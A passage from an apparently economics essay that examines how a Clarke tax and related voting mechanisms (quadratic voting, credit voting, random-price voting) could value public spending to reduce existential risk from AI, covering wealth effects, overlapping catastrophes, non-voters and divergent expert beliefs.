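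These results are hard to reconcile with the value of a statistical life. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' income, or about $88,000 per person at Jones's figure of $56,000 for average yearly consumption. This spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch appears to come from the March 2025 version's formula for the best level of spending, which weighs the value of a person's remaining life against the loss of one year's consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

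If we count the cost of all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys safety worth about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. The share of simulations in which any spending is worthwhile would also fall well below the reported two-thirds. The case for spending would then depend on the risk being larger than the baseline assumes. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the first dollar buys safety worth about $2.10, and the best level of spending is again around 8 percent of GDP a year.

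In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises the paper's boldness but questions several of its assumptions. He points out that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that the cost of limiting it was fairly clear, while the AI risk is more speculative and what the money would buy is less obvious. He also lists reasons to distrust the researchers' forecasts, such as the wording of the questions and critics' complaint that people already worried about extinction ran the survey.

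Lashkari also objects that Jones treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, when most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. This matters especially for ballot design. If he is right, even a testing institute is partly a delay, and its $100 tax bill leaves out what people would lose from that delay. Lashkari also asks whether extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. The value of a statistical life covers only those deaths.

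The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would pay much more than Jones recommends, up to 87.5 percent of consumption every year if growth reaches 30 percent. Part of the difference comes from the size of the risk, which is 10 percent, and part from the fast-growing future the planner is protecting. People in that future could give up most of their consumption and soon be richer than anyone is today, whereas present-day citizens would have to pay out of present-day incomes.

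Shulman and Thornley's calculation is closest to what a Clarke tax requires, because it values a particular set of programmes at a stated cost. The United States would spend less than $400 billion over ten years on reducing the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Shulman and Thornley assume that this would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At a low value of $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7 percent a year, as if all the protection came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion.

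The benefit is about $1,960 per American, and the cost is about $1,210. The 0.1-point risk reduction is a judgement, and they think 0.5 is more realistic. With the higher estimate and less cautious values for lives and discounting, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. AI accounts for only about $10 billion of the spending, or $30 per American. At $10 million a life, the AI spending would break even if it lowered each American's risk of death by 3 in a million.

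These figures are estimates rather than bids. Each is an average value of reducing risk, taken from job risks and similar choices, multiplied by an assumed risk reduction, so the figures can't show how much citizens' values differ or how many people would vote against a programme at their cost share. A government could use them to judge whether a programme is worth putting to citizens and what range of bids to expect.

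### When a dollar stops being a dollar

The proof that people can never gain by lying assumes that a dollar matters equally to a person however much money they have left. This is roughly true for a $100 tax but not for one that takes half of someone's savings.

Suppose a citizen has $10,000, and losing a given percentage of her money is equally painful however much she has. She would pay at most $2,000 for a safety programme, so having $8,000 and the programme is as good as having $10,000 without it. The programme is therefore worth a 25 percent increase in her wealth. But her share of the cost is $5,000. If the programme goes ahead, she will have $5,000 left, which together with the programme is as good as $6,250 without it. She would therefore pay up to $3,750 to stop it.

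Her honest bid of $2,000 gives a net value of −$3,000, which understates how much she wants to stop the programme. If the others' net values add up to +$3,400, the programme passes and she ends up with the equivalent of $6,250. If she bids $1,000 instead, her net value is −$4,000, the programme fails, and she pays a Clarke tax of $3,400. She keeps $6,600, so bidding dishonestly leaves her $350 better off.

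Changing the question solves this for a yes-or-no decision. Supporters can still state the most they would pay for the programme, while people who expect to lose should state the most they would pay to stop it, given their share. Both then do best by answering truthfully. No such question works when citizens choose among several sizes of programme. How much more a citizen would pay for the full size than for half depends on how much tax she would already be paying, which depends on other people's bids, so her best answer can change with what she expects them to bid.

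Even if everyone is honest, people can't bid more than they have or can borrow. A woman with $3,000 who can't get a loan can bid at most $3,000, even if she thinks the programme will save her life. People with less money also bid less when they could afford more, because they need each dollar more. Lashkari cites estimates that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5 to 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent. A person with a tenth of someone else's income would therefore pay between a tenth and a third as much for the same protection. Adding up the bids thus gives the richer person's safety three to ten times as much weight.

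The simplest remedy is to hold the vote on a small programme. If the institute costs $100 and is worth $1,000 to a typical adult, wealth limits few people's bids, and a pivotal citizen's tax is unlikely to ruin her. But the result doesn't show what a large programme is worth. People who would pay $1,000 for a cut of 0.01 points wouldn't necessarily pay $100,000 for a full point.

Fewer people lose from the programme if cost shares rise with income. Suppose the programme is worth $1,000 to a person who earns $60,000 and $250 to one who earns $15,000. If each has to pay $400, the poorer person loses $150. If shares are proportional to income and the richer person still pays $400, the poorer person pays $100 and gains $150, so she no longer has a reason to oppose the programme. But her safety still counts for a quarter as much as the richer person's in the programme's total value, because cost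 shares only affect what each person pays.

To change that, the government could weight the bids. Suppose it multiplies a poor citizen's net value by four before adding it to the total. If she is pivotal, she then pays a quarter of the others' weighted net loss. She gains from changing the decision when her true net value exceeds this tax, which is exactly when four times that value exceeds the others' weighted net loss. So truthful bidding is still her best strategy, as long as a dollar matters equally to her over the range she might pay.

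Weighting has its own problems. The government must choose the weights, and it cannot learn from the bids how much more a dollar matters to a poor person. It would also need reliable income records, fixed before the vote. A rich opponent could pay a poor neighbour to bid for him, since each dollar she reports counts four times. A programme can also pass even if its total value in money is less than its cost. For example, if one citizen with a weight of four gains $100 and another with a weight of one loses $300, the weighted total is +$100, so the programme passes. Someone who thinks a dollar matters four times as much to the first citizen would welcome this result. The second citizen would probably object, with some justification, that it is redistribution.

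I expect a government to get the most useful answer from small programmes with income-related shares, and to need weights mainly when the stakes are large.

### Adding up several catastrophes

A government that used the mechanism for AI might also use it for pandemics and nuclear war, but it could not simply add the results together. Martin and Pindyck (2014) show why in *Averting Catastrophes*, using a model in which disasters destroy part of people's consumption rather than killing them. They measure willingness to pay as the share of consumption that society would give up for ever.

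In one of their examples, society would give up 60 percent of consumption to avert one catastrophe and 20 percent to avert another, but only 61.7 percent to avert both. After paying 60 percent for the first, people have so little left that each further dollar matters more to them, and the second catastrophe would also destroy fewer dollars. Averting it is then worth only 4.3 percent of what remains. If averting it costs 10 percent, society should not do it, even though it would be worth doing if this were the only catastrophe.

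The general rule in their model is

(1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 = the sum of (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 over all the catastrophes,

where wᵢ is the willingness to pay to avert each catastrophe alone, w is the willingness to pay to avert them all, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The example uses an η of 3. Whenever η is greater than 1, as most estimates suggest, w is less than the sum of the separate amounts.

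The same rule applies to parts of a single risk. If averting a catastrophe is worth 60 percent of consumption, halving its likelihood is worth about 47 percent, and cutting its likelihood by a tenth is worth 19 percent. Adding up the results of ten separate votes, each on a tenth of the original likelihood, would seem to show that people would give up 190 percent of their consumption. This limits the remedy of asking about small programmes. A government that splits one expensive AI policy into many low-cost measures, each with its own vote, could get approval for every measure and still end up with a package that citizens would reject.

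Programmes can also overlap in what they achieve. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, so the total risk is 1 percent. One programme halves the first chance and another halves the second. Either alone would remove half a percentage point, but both together would remove only three-quarters of a point. An AI testing institute and a limit on training large models might overlap in the same way.

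The solution in both cases is to have citizens bid on whole packages, using Tideman and Tullock's extension of the tax to several options. The number of packages doubles with each added programme, so three programmes make eight packages and ten make 1,024. Nobody would fill in a ballot with 1,024 values, so a government would have to choose a short list. Separate votes are accurate enough when the programmes don't overlap and are together small compared with people's incomes.

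### People who cannot bid

If the United States held the vote, about 250 million adults could bid. A global catastrophe, as Shulman and Thornley define it, would threaten about 9 billion people, fewer than 4 percent of them American. People in other countries could not bid, and neither could children, who have the most years to lose, or anyone not yet born.

Other people's bids would reflect some of their interests. Parents would presumably pay for their children's safety as well as their own, and some citizens would pay to protect foreigners or future generations. Shulman and Thornley call this "altruistic willingness to pay" and argue that governments should count it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to shelters that could help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

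Counting altruism can distort the total if people consider how a programme benefits others but not what others pay for it. Suppose Ana adds $50 to her bid because the programme would make Ben safer. She should also subtract something because Ben has to pay for it. If everyone leaves out that subtraction, the government will spend more than people want. Future people will not pay for a programme that today's taxpayers fund, so Shulman and Thornley see no reason to exclude concern for them on these grounds. The same reasoning seems to apply to foreigners who pay nothing.

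The case for going further is that a child's life is worth no less because her parents are poor or indifferent. On this view, the government should add an amount for everyone the catastrophe would kill, whether or not any citizen would pay to save them. The Biden administration did something similar for climate change when it included harm to people in other countries in its estimate of the harm from carbon emissions. The amounts could be large. When Jones adds one future generation as big as the present one, the average best spending in his simulations rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent of GDP, though the doubt about his formula applies to both figures.

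Shulman and Thornley oppose doing this for future people. They argue that if the government treated the nonexistence of future people as an overwhelming loss, it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley would rather persuade citizens to care more about the future and let the bids rise. They cite a survey in which 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity, and 50 percent did so after a prompt to consider the long-term consequences.

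Voter acceptance is a reasonable test of whether a policy will last, but a weaker test of what the government owes to people who have no vote. The survey suggests that voters' answers may depend on whether the ballot mentions those people.

Another possibility for foreigners is to let their governments join and pay. Shulman and Thornley imagine a programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not fund it alone, but a group of countries that split the cost would all gain.

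Children and future people cannot pay, and an official who bid for them would not be risking her own money, so the Clarke tax would give her no reason to bid accurately. The government could instead choose a fixed sum on their behalf before the bidding starts and add it to the total. Since no citizen can change this sum, truthful bids are still best. But if the citizens' net values add up to −$50 million and the government adds $80 million for children and future people, the programme goes ahead and leaves the voters $50 million worse off in total, before any Clarke taxes. A government that does this should publish the total with and without the addition, so that voters can see how much they are paying for other people's safety.

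## Separating what people value from what they believe about AI

Citizens may not believe a ballot's statement that the testing institute would lower each person's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points. An honest bid is the risk reduction a citizen expects, multiplied by the value she places on each unit of reduction. Suppose Maria and Tom both value their lives at $10 million (their value of a statistical life). Maria accepts the official figure and bids $1,000. Tom thinks the institute would miss nearly every dangerous model, so he expects a reduction of 0.0001 percentage points and bids $10.

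Two people who agreed on a cut of 0.001 points, but valued their lives at $100 million and $1 million, would make the same bids as Maria and Tom. The total of $1,010 would then be what the programme is worth to them. Maria and Tom's bids also total $1,010, but the programme is worth $2,000 to the two of them if Maria is right about the institute, and $20 if Tom is right. If it costs them $400, the bids are enough to get it adopted, but whether they should want it depends on a fact about AI testing that no one can learn from the bids.

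Adding up bids in effect averages people's beliefs. Maria and Tom's bids add up to the same total as if both expected a cut of 0.00505 points, the average of their estimates. A few people with extreme views can change this average a lot. If one citizen in a hundred expects a cut of a full point and the other 99 expect none, the total is the same as if everyone believed the official 0.01. Rich people's beliefs also count for more. If Maria were wealthy enough to value her life at $40 million, her opinion of AI testing would count four times as much as Tom's, which is even harder to defend than giving extra weight to her safety.

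### When other people's evidence would change a bid

Clarke's guarantee depends on each citizen knowing what the programme is worth to her. If Tom would change his bid after seeing Maria's evidence, their values are what economists call interdependent, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose the institute costs three citizens $100 each. It is worth $240 to each of them if the next AI models have a flaw that testing can catch, and nothing otherwise. At first everyone thinks there is a 1/2 chance of a flaw. Each citizen then investigates separately and finds either a warning or a reassurance, which is right two times in three. A citizen who finds a warning raises her estimate to 2/3 and bids $160, while one who finds a reassurance lowers it to 1/3 and bids $80.

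| Warnings found | Sum of net values bid | Decision | Value to each, given all the evidence | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +$180 | Adopt | $213 | Adopt |
| 2 | +$100 | Adopt | $160 | Adopt |
| 1 | +$20 | Adopt | $80 | Reject |
| 0 | −$60 | Reject | $27 | Reject |

When only one of the three citizens finds a warning, all three bid honestly and the institute goes ahead, although together they have enough evidence to know that it isn't worth the money. The citizen who found the warning does worst. She is pivotal and owes a $40 tax on top of her $100 share, so she pays $140 for something worth $80.

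She could have avoided this by bidding less. Her $160 changes the decision only if both of the others found reassurances, and in that case she would want to oppose the institute. If she bids $100 instead, the institute fails in that case but still goes ahead if either of the others found a warning. But if everyone who finds a warning bids $100, the institute also fails when there are two warnings, even though it is then worth $160 to each person. The best bid now depends on how other people bid.

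These three could tell one another what they found, because they all want the same decision. Sharing findings gets harder when citizens also differ in how much they value safety.

### What no payment rule can find out

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved that when citizens privately know both what they value and what they believe about AI, usually no payment rule can guarantee the efficient decision. The result holds even if the budget doesn't have to balance, so subsidies would not help.

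Suppose that only Maria has studied AI, and that Tom, who values his life at $10 million, will believe whatever she found. The institute costs $800 each. Maria may value her life at $10 million and have evidence that the institute would cut each person's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, or she may value her life at $20 million and have evidence of a 0.005-point cut. The institute is worth $1,000 to her in both cases, but it is worth $1,000 to Tom if her evidence shows the larger cut and only $500 if it shows the smaller one. The total value is therefore $2,000 or $1,500. Since the total cost is $1,600, the government should fund the institute only if her evidence shows the larger cut.

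Whether the evidence is weak or strong, Maria gains $200 from adoption and values any payment the government attaches to her answer the same. So she has no more reason to report weak evidence when it is weak than when it is strong. The government could offer her exactly $200 if the programme fails, which would leave her indifferent and perhaps willing to tell the truth. But if the institute were worth $1,010 to her, she would claim the evidence was strong even when it was weak.

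The example follows one in their 1999 working paper of the same title, about an auction in which part of each bidder's information also affects the other bidder's value. The outcome is inefficient even if this effect is very small, though the loss would presumably be small too.

Their main theorem covers a citizen who knows something about each of several options. Suppose Maria has one finding about the institute and another about a pause in training. An efficient rule requires that

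(effect of the institute finding on Maria) / (effect of the pause finding on Maria) = (effect of the institute finding on everyone) / (effect of the pause finding on everyone),

where "everyone" includes Maria. If each finding is worth $1 to her, but they are worth $5 and $50 to everyone, the ratios are 1 and 1/10 and the condition fails. It holds if her findings matter only to her, which is Clarke's case, or if they matter equally to everybody. Otherwise it would take a coincidence.

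If each citizen's information can be reduced to a single number, a much weaker condition is enough to avoid the impossibility result. The proof also assumes that citizens' information is statistically independent, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call their most restrictive assumption. That assumption fails when people follow the same news about AI.

Even a roughly efficient decision is harder to guarantee with public goods than in auctions. In *Interdependent Public Projects*, Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022) study rules that may choose at random but always make honesty the best policy, whatever the random outcome. They construct a case in which no such rule can guarantee a better result than picking a project at random. For projects from which people can be excluded, such as a library, they found a rule that guarantees at least a quarter of the greatest possible value under similar assumptions.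 But a government can't exclude anyone from a lower risk of extinction, so that guarantee doesn't apply here. The first result describes a worst case, however, and an ordinary vote might go much better.

### Paying after the outcome

Mezzetti (2004) showed in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* that efficiency is possible if the government delays the payments. Citizens first report what they know, and the government makes its decision. Once they see how the decision turned out for them, they report that too. Each citizen then receives a final payment that rises with the benefits the others report. If Maria exaggerated her evidence and the institute proved nearly useless, Tom would report a small benefit and Maria would receive less, so she does best by helping the government choose well.

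Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* that in the second round, a citizen's report of her own benefit doesn't affect her payment, so she has no positive reason to be accurate.

AI catastrophe poses a more basic difficulty because extinction would leave nobody to report the outcome or collect the money. Survival would provide almost no evidence about whether Maria or Tom is right. If the risk over ten years is 1 percent without the institute, the chance of surviving with it is 99.01 percent if Maria is right and 99.0001 percent if Tom is. Ten safe years would therefore favour her view over his by a factor of only 1.0001.

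Bergemann and colleagues replace the second round of reports with data the government collects after its decision. If values rise in proportion to the unknown quantity, as bids do with the size of the risk reduction, an unbiased estimate of that quantity is enough to make honest reporting each person's best choice when the others are honest. They apply this to online advertising, where clicks provide the estimate. An AI testing institute would also produce some data, such as how many models it rejected and how many flaws it missed but outsiders found. The government could base payments on these results, but someone would still have to judge how much rejecting a model lowers the chance of extinction.

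### How far beliefs about AI diverge

Experts disagree about AI risk far more than their uncertainty about testing methods could explain. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts two prominent AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, although 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. AI safety researchers tended to disagree that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.27 and respondents in industry 3.57. The sample included only about ten safety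 researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and just a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

The answers also tended to be correlated. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that humans could always switch them off and that the risks are overstated. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about what kind of thing AI will be, and a few more test results might not resolve it.

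Estimates outside the profession are just as far apart. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned people attending a talk at Harvard in March 2026. The talk was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the audience was not typical. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was about 50 percent, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares compare this with a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question without that assumption. The researchers' median was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

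Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate 18 risks separately for likelihood and impact. Voters gave higher ratings on both. The two groups agreed more on how the risks compared with one another, and both considered existential risks less likely than economic ones but more damaging.

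Suppose everyone values their life at $10 million and expects the institute to remove 1 percent of whatever risk there is. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent would bid $5,000, and someone who puts it at 50 percent would bid $50,000. Among the researchers in the 2023 survey, the median bid would be $5,000 and the average $16,200. A Clarke tax adds up the bids, so the minority with high estimates would make the total more than three times what it would be if everyone bid the median. By comparison, the US Department of Transportation's highest figure for the value of a statistical life is less than two and a half times its lowest.

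### Bidding on a stated risk reduction

The simplest way to remove beliefs from the bids is to tell everyone to assume the same cut in risk, 0.01 points. Maria and Tom would then both answer $1,000. A survey can ask people to assume this, although their answers often vary too little with the size of a risk.

With a real tax, Tom has good reason to ignore the instruction. Suppose his cost share is $100 and the other citizens' net values total −$500. If he bids $1,000, the programme is adopted and he pays $600 for something he thinks is worth $10. Under Clarke's rule, he does best to base his bid on the institute he expects to get, whatever the ballot tells him to imagine.

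The government could ask citizens to state a value for each of several possible cuts in risk, then use the value for the cut that an independent panel chooses. This works only for people who trust the panel. If Tom expects to consider the institute useless whatever the panel concludes, he should write $10 for every cut.

Researchers could also hold the vote on a programme whose effect is well known, such as road barriers, and apply the resulting value of a life to AI risk. This avoids most of the factual dispute, but it assumes that people value protection from extinction the way they value protection from car crashes.

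### Collecting beliefs before bids

A government could instead ask for beliefs first, publish a single estimate, and then invite bids. *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) shows how this can work. In the three-citizen example, each citizen would report a warning or a reassurance. After one warning and two reassurances, the government would announce that the chance of a flaw is 1/3. All three would then bid $80, and the institute would correctly be rejected. Clarke's proof applies again because everyone has the same information when they bid.

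Citizens still need a reason to be honest in the first stage. In McLean and Postlewaite's example with three bidders, anyone whose report matches the majority gets a reward. Someone who has found a warning thinks the others are more likely to have found warnings too, so if they report honestly, she has the best chance of the reward if she reports honestly too. The method requires people's evidence to be correlated in this way.

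The rewards can be small if nobody's evidence counts for much. In McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*, the most that a citizen can gain by lying about her information is

2M(n − 1)d,

where M is the largest value anyone could place on an option, n is the number of citizens, and d is how far her lie moves the pooled probabilities. If citizens draw their evidence separately from the same source, d usually shrinks exponentially as n grows. The total reward needed to keep everyone honest then falls towards zero.

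Evidence about AI is less evenly spread. An engineer who has seen a company's internal test results may know something that would by itself change the estimate, so she would need a large reward. Requiring the company to disclose the results would probably be cheaper. The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what the evidence implies. If respondents don't, the majority reward may lead them to guess the popular answer.

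How the government combines the reports also matters. Suppose 250 million adults each report the cut in risk they expect, and the government publishes the average. If everyone accepts the published figure and values their own life at $10 million, a single citizen who reports 100 percentage points instead of nearly zero raises the total of all bids by about $10 million. She owes no Clarke tax for doing so. Publishing the median would prevent one report from having this much effect, but it would also ignore the few people who had unusually good evidence.

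A small panel of experts may be better informed, but each member has more influence on the result. If 19 members of a 20-person panel report 0.01 points and the last reports 0.03 instead of 0.01, the published average rises by a tenth, which adds $25 billion to the total of $250 billion.

### Informing citizens before they bid

If citizens studied the same evidence and drew the same conclusions, any remaining differences between their bids would come from their values. They have little incentive to study the evidence, but a government could arrange briefings and discussions before the vote.

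There is little evidence on how such sessions would affect beliefs about AI risk. At the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book, gave a short talk, and then Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Nine of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

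The newcomers' average estimate rose by 12 points. If they expected the institute to remove 1 percent of the risk, this rise would add $12,000 to each bid, far more than the $1,000 in Maria's original bid. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They also found no clear relation between familiarity with the subject and people's estimates before the event, but afterwards less familiar people tended to give higher estimates, so the discussion didn't bring newcomers and experts closer together.

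A government would therefore need to know how much the briefing affected the bids. It could randomly assign citizens to briefings by different speakers and compare the average bids. If the averages differed by thousands of dollars, the total would depend heavily on who gave the briefings.

### Whose beliefs should count

There is a case for leaving the size of the risk reduction to experts, just as a town wouldn't ask residents to vote on how much weight a new bridge can carry. It is a question of fact, most citizens have never studied it, and everyone bears the consequences of a wrong answer. Citizens would then decide only what safety is worth to them.

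The difficulty is choosing the experts. Judging by Field's survey, a panel of safety researchers and a panel of industry engineers would probably reach very different conclusions. Field found that the people least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Their views might deserve less weight for that reason, but people who already think a risk is imaginary have little reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents, meanwhile, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that experts may have an incentive to play down risks that their own work creates.

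The case for using citizens' own beliefs is that citizens will pay the tax and live with the danger. Tom may reasonably object to paying $100 because a panel he distrusts says he will get $1,000 worth of safety. A programme that most taxpayers think useless may not survive the next election, even if it works. But these are mainly reasons to give citizens a say in the decision, and they don't make the average of citizens' guesses a good estimate of what the institute would do.

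A practical compromise is to tax the bids as usual and ask each citizen, on the same ballot, how much risk reduction she expects. Dividing each bid by the expected reduction gives $100,000 per percentage point for both Maria and Tom, so they disagree only about the facts. Together they would pay $200,000 per point, so the $400 programme is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.002 points. Experts may find it easier to agree on whether the institute would pass that threshold than on its exact effect.

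The question about beliefs is the weak point, because no payment depends on the answer. If Tom carelessly writes 0.001 instead of 0.0001, he appears to value his life at $1 million. If he writes zero, the division is impossible. The government should therefore rely on large groups of answers rather than individual ones, and publish the break-even risk reduction next to the total bid.

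## Choosing between the Clarke tax and other payment rules

The Clarke tax raises money that the government can't return to citizens without weakening their incentive to bid honestly, and the rare citizen whose bid changes the decision can owe a huge amount. The four payment rules below each avoid one or both of these problems but give up something that the Clarke tax guarantees.

### Quadratic voting

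Under quadratic voting, citizens buy votes for or against a programme, and each pays the square of the number she buys. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and four cost $16. The programme goes ahead if the votes for it outnumber the votes against. Suppose the five citizens each buy one vote for every $100 of net value.

| Citizen | Net value | Votes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +$400 | +4 | $16.00 |
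| Second | +$150 | +1.5 | $2.25 |
| Third | −$100 | −1 | $1.00 |
| Fourth | −$150 | −1.5 | $2.25 |
| Fifth | −$200 | −2 | $4.00 |
| Sum | +$100 | +1 | $25.50 |

The programme passes, as it does under Clarke's rule.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, explain why people might buy votes in proportion to their net values. A little extra voting power is worth a citizen's net value, u, multiplied by the chance, p, that one more vote changes the decision. When she already has v votes, its cost is 2v dollars per vote. She therefore stops buying when

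2v = p × u, or v = (p/2) × u.

If p is 2 percent, the first citizen stops at four votes, where both sides equal $8. If p is the same for everyone, citizens buy votes in proportion to their net value, so the side with more at stake wins.

Only a squared price makes citizens buy votes in proportion to their net values. If they paid the cube of their votes, their purchases would rise with the square root of their net values. The two supporters would then have about 32 votes for every 36 their opponents had, and the programme would fail. At a flat price, anyone who found one vote worth buying would want the next one just as much.

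Five people would not face the same p, because the first citizen's votes alone have such a large effect on the result. Lalley and Weyl prove that p is not exactly equal even in a large group. But it is nearly equal for everyone except people with the most extreme values, and the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

In a large, evenly divided population, quadratic voting costs each citizen about as much as she would expect to pay in Clarke tax. With 100 million citizens and the other assumptions behind the earlier estimate of 2 cents, someone with a net value of $1,000 would buy about a seventh of a vote, also for 2 cents. But under quadratic voting she knows her bill in advance. A citizen with a net value of $100,000 would pay $200, whereas under Clarke's rule she would have a 1 in 250 chance of a bill averaging $50,000. The government could collect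 $200 much more easily, and each dollar is more likely to matter equally to her when the bill is $200 than when it is $50,000. This is a strong point in favour of quadratic voting on AI risk, since a few people may care enormously about it.

### What can go wrong with bought votes

Clarke's guarantee holds whatever citizens believe about one another's bids. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), the equivalent result for quadratic voting assumes that voters agree on the chance that an extra vote will be decisive. Suppose the first citizen thinks this chance is 1 percent while the others think it is 2 percent. She then buys two votes instead of four, the vote total falls to −1, and the programme is rejected.

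For the same reason, votes are hard to convert into dollar values. Four votes imply a net value of $400 if the buyer put the chance at 2 percent, but $800 if she put it at 1 percent. In a national vote the chance would be tiny, and few people could guess it to within a factor of ten. Quadratic voting can therefore lead to a good decision without giving a usable figure for willingness to pay.

Extreme voters are a danger when most people are on the same side. Suppose 100 million citizens value the programme at an average of $1 each after costs, for a total of $100 million. Few supporters expect their votes to matter, so they buy hardly any. If the most any opponent could lose is $10,000, Lalley and Weyl's analysis implies that supporters would win by about 100 votes. If the margin were smaller, some opponents would find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to win, and supporters would respond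 by buying more. At a margin of 100, only an opponent who stood to lose about $10,000 would consider it, and the chance that such a person exists is inversely proportional to the population.

This protection depends on everyone knowing the largest possible loss. Suppose the voters have overlooked an AI executive who would lose $1 million. She could overturn the decision for a little over $10,000. Under Clarke's rule, overturning it would cost her $100 million, the full net loss to everyone else, so she would leave the decision alone.

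She could do it even more cheaply with help, because a hundred votes cost one person $10,000, while a hundred employees who buy one vote each pay $100 in total. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* cites work by Glen Weyl that found the rule somewhat robust to certain kinds of collusion and fraud. A government would still need to prevent people from voting under several names and employers from organising their staff to buy votes.

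Both rules favor the wealthy. Pivato points out that in 2007 the top tenth of American earners received nearly half of all income. If bids were proportional to income, this tenth could effectively control the outcome, whether the vote used a Clarke tax or let people buy votes with money.

Pivato's remedy replaces the Clarke tax with a lottery. Citizens bid on a scale from zero to one, and a pivotal citizen faces a chance of paying a fixed fee that depends on her wealth. The chance depends on how much she harms the other side. A 20 percent chance of paying the fee is twice as bad for her as a 10 percent chance, however much a dollar matters to her, so the method also does not require quasilinear preferences. After each referendum, the government raises the fee for any wealth group that had more influence per person than average.

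The method needs a long series of referenda and assumes that rich and poor people care equally strongly about politics on average. It also caps each person's bid at the harm the fee would do them. Pivato suggests that with a fee of perhaps a few thousand dollars, this cap would constrain fewer than 1 percent of voters in a typical middle-class group. It would constrain many more in a vote on preventing human extinction.

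### Votes bought with credits

Another way to reduce the influence of wealth is to give every voter the same number of artificial credits, which they can spend only on votes. Suppose a voter spends her 100 credits on eight votes for AI testing, which cost 64 credits, and six for flood defences, which cost 36. If she thinks her votes are equally likely to change either outcome, she values the testing a third more than the flood defences.

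Her ballot doesn't show what either programme is worth to her in money. A millionaire who would pay $8,000 for the testing and $6,000 for the flood defences would fill in the same ballot as someone who would pay $8 and $6. Voters can spend their credits only on votes, so using them on one issue just leaves fewer votes for the others. The government could add an option with a known cash value, such as a $50 tax rebate for everybody, and compare the votes for it with the votes for AI testing. The comparison would still be unreliable if voters expected one of the two votes to be closer than the other.

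In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House used credits in a quadratic vote to help decide which bills to fund. The Colorado Sun reported that more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for $40 million. The year before, each member had cast 15 votes for 15 different bills, which, according to appropriations committee chair Chris Hansen, produced a "big blob" of bills with similar support. The quadratic vote gave a clearer ranking, with a bill on unequal pay between men and women at the top.

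Two of the session's most important measures, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, got fewer votes. Hansen believes members didn't want to waste votes on bills that would get funding anyway. If so, that fits the formula, in which a citizen buys few votes when p is small, however much she values the programme. A low score for an AI safety programme could likewise mean that voters thought it was sure to pass.

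In the Colorado experiment, party leaders still had a large role in choosing the bills, and the Senate used a simple ranking instead of quadratic voting because members feared computer glitches. In January 2024, a Denver judge ruled that the anonymous votes broke the state's open meetings law. As Roberts reports in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*, the judge called the process "a useful tool" but barred legislators from using it without full transparency. He objected to the secrecy, not the pricing of votes, so the ruling would not obviously apply to citizens, who normally vote in secret.

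### Random-price voting

A government that mainly wants a money figure could ask each citizen for the highest tax she would accept in return for the programme, and then draw a price at random. If a majority named at least that price, the programme goes ahead and everyone pays that price. Otherwise nobody pays. Messer, Poe and colleagues (2008), in *Social Preferences and Voting*, adapted this rule from a method for private goods, in which a person states a bid and buys the item if a random price is no higher than the bid.

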